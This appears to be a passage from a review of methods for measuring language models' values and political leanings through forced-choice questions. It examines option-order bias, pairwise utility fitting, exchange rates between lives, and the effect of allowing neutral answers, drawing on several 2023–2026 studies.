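Fixed answers allow comparisons on a scale that would be impractical with free text. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven models take the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people under three conditions, for a total of about 260 million answers. Free-text replies would take far longer to generate, and someone would still have to classify them. Bernardelle and colleagues also cite David Rozado (2024), who found that models' political leanings point in the same direction across different questionnaires.

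Their own results show that forced answers are not arbitrary. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the invented people moved Llama-3.1-70B's average position by 4.7 points on the economic scale and 7.2 on the social scale. Reordering the options moved it by about 0.1 points, and rewording the prompt moved it by 0.7. The much smaller Mistral 7B was less stable, with shifts of 1.2 and 1.6 points.

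These results show that a large model's answers change with the role it is playing. This is useful for studying roles but doesn't establish that the model has an attitude of its own. Agreement across questionnaires is better evidence of a general leaning, though it is less convincing if all the questionnaires use fixed answer options, since the same response habit could then affect every result.

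GYROval's results support using forced answers to compare models, but not to measure one model's values in isolation. On average, models chose the secular or freedom-oriented action 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The models' rankings were more stable across roles than these percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both of the test's scales, though some mid-ranked models changed position considerably, and one ranged from 4th to 19th.

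A tendency to pick the first or second option could produce some of that stability. GYROval always showed each scenario's options in the same order. Among the 141 scenarios in which the researchers could automatically identify the secular or freedom-oriented action, it came second in 129. Suppose two models have the same values and no preference on 20% of the scenarios, but one settles these by picking the first option and the other by picking the second. Their scores would differ by about 17 percentage points in every role, and the ranking would look stable. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effects in a pilot, but its records lack details such as the sample size. They plan to repeat the test with both orders.

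### Does forcing weaken or strengthen measured values?

Didenko and colleagues also review earlier findings on how forced choice changes a model's apparent values. They present two studies as having opposite results, but the studies tested different things and don't contradict each other.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey, such as the respondent's sex and whether they had health insurance. The models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, most models gave every answer a similar probability. The models therefore seemed to represent whichever group had the most evenly spread answers.

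This is a serious warning about reading values into survey answers. But the main test compared one order of fixed options with another, so it couldn't show what happens when a model no longer has to choose. Most of the models had not been trained as chatbots, and the census questions were about facts, not values.

*Break the Checkbox* (2025) compared forced and freer answers, using the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about cultural differences. It found stronger "cultural alignment", meaning a closer match between a model's answers and those of a human culture, when models did not have to choose from a list. This is different from having stronger values, since a model could match a moderate population better by becoming less extreme. Both studies also found that reordering the options changed the answers, which is evidence that fixed options can distort what a survey measures.

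Other results in the review are mixed. One study found that models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. In a small check for another benchmark, five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 were balanced. The effect of forcing a choice probably depends on what the model would otherwise have written. If the model would have taken a side, the forced pick may match that side, but if it would have given a balanced answer, any pick makes its view look stronger.

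### Building a scale from pairs

Researchers can also look for a model's values in the pattern of many forced choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

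The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. In their formula, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve from the dot-image experiment. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

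The formula fitted larger models better, and their choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in these models in a meaningful sense.

The consistency also appears in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) replaced questions about hypothetical outcomes with choices between real tasks, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But it cites a study that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

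Coherent choices show that a model follows a stable rule, but not that it cares about the outcomes. A person who had to say which of two strangers' surnames they preferred could always pick the one that comes first alphabetically. Their choices would contain no cycles and would be perfectly predictable, even if they didn't care about surnames.

The most striking results are "exchange rates" between lives. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They calculate such rates by assuming that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of people saved. In a simple version, saving N people from group X has utility a(X) + b ln N, so the exchange rate between groups X and Y is

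e^((a(Y) − a(X)) / b).

A rate of ten means only that the choice of group matters as much as a tenfold difference in numbers. If b is 1 and the variances are one half, the model would save the favoured group about 99% of the time when the numbers are equal. If b is 0.1, with the same variances, it would do so only 59% of the time, but the exchange rate would still be ten to one. A slight bias can therefore produce the same rate as a strong one if the model is also less sensitive to numbers.

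### What swapping the order reveals

Mazeika and colleagues give an example of how swapping the options can expose indifference. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and different sums of money:

| Sum offered | Pick with money listed first | Pick with car listed first | Average share for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car | 0% |
| $3,000 | Money | Car | 50% |
| $10,000 | Money | Money | 100% |

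At $3,000 the model picked "A" whichever option came first. Asking in only one order would have suggested a firm preference, but averaging the two orders gives each option 50%. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the same letter. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B".

They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. This is a good reason to average, but it is weak evidence that choosing by letter reflects indifference, because averaging would also help if the preference for "A" were an ordinary bias unrelated to the outcomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on census questions and treated it as bias.

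A strong enough position bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would pick the car 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) if position had no effect. If listing an option first adds 5 to its log-odds and listing it second subtracts 5, the model picks the car 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% when it comes second. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds would recover the preference, but if the model answered ten times in each order, it would usually pick "A" every time, leaving too little information to calculate the log-odds.

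Swapping the order of the options also can't distinguish indifference from conflict, in which both options matter but are hard to compare. A better test would improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it is in conflict, the extra $100 may not change its answers. The published example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, which is enough to settle the choice in either case.

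### Letting the model say "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option to test whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than others. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, showing every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

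Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the format. But a model with no leaning should have given every country about the same score on the four-point scale too, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The forced answers may have exposed a leaning too weak to matter when the model could stay neutral. Or training may have made the model more likely to answer "No preference", much as some people say "don't know" to hide an unpopular opinion. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it covers only one model and one topic.

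*Mind the Gap* provides a more useful test because it checks whether stated values predict choices elsewhere. Models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values separately from each set of answers and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

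When both parts forced a choice, the correlation between Llama-3.1-405B's stated values and its choices was about 0.2. Allowing the neutral answers "equal" and "depends" only in the questions about values raised it to about 0.7. The researchers left the neutral answers out of the ranking, so the remaining picks probably reflected the model's stronger preferences. For this model, forcing an answer to every question had hidden a real connection between values and choices.

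Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation near or below zero for many models. Many models stayed neutral so often that too few picks remained for a reliable ranking, so this result doesn't mean their values and actions conflicted. Forcing a choice in the dilemmas is also realistic when an AI system has to act, though a chatbot can often ask users what they want before taking a side.
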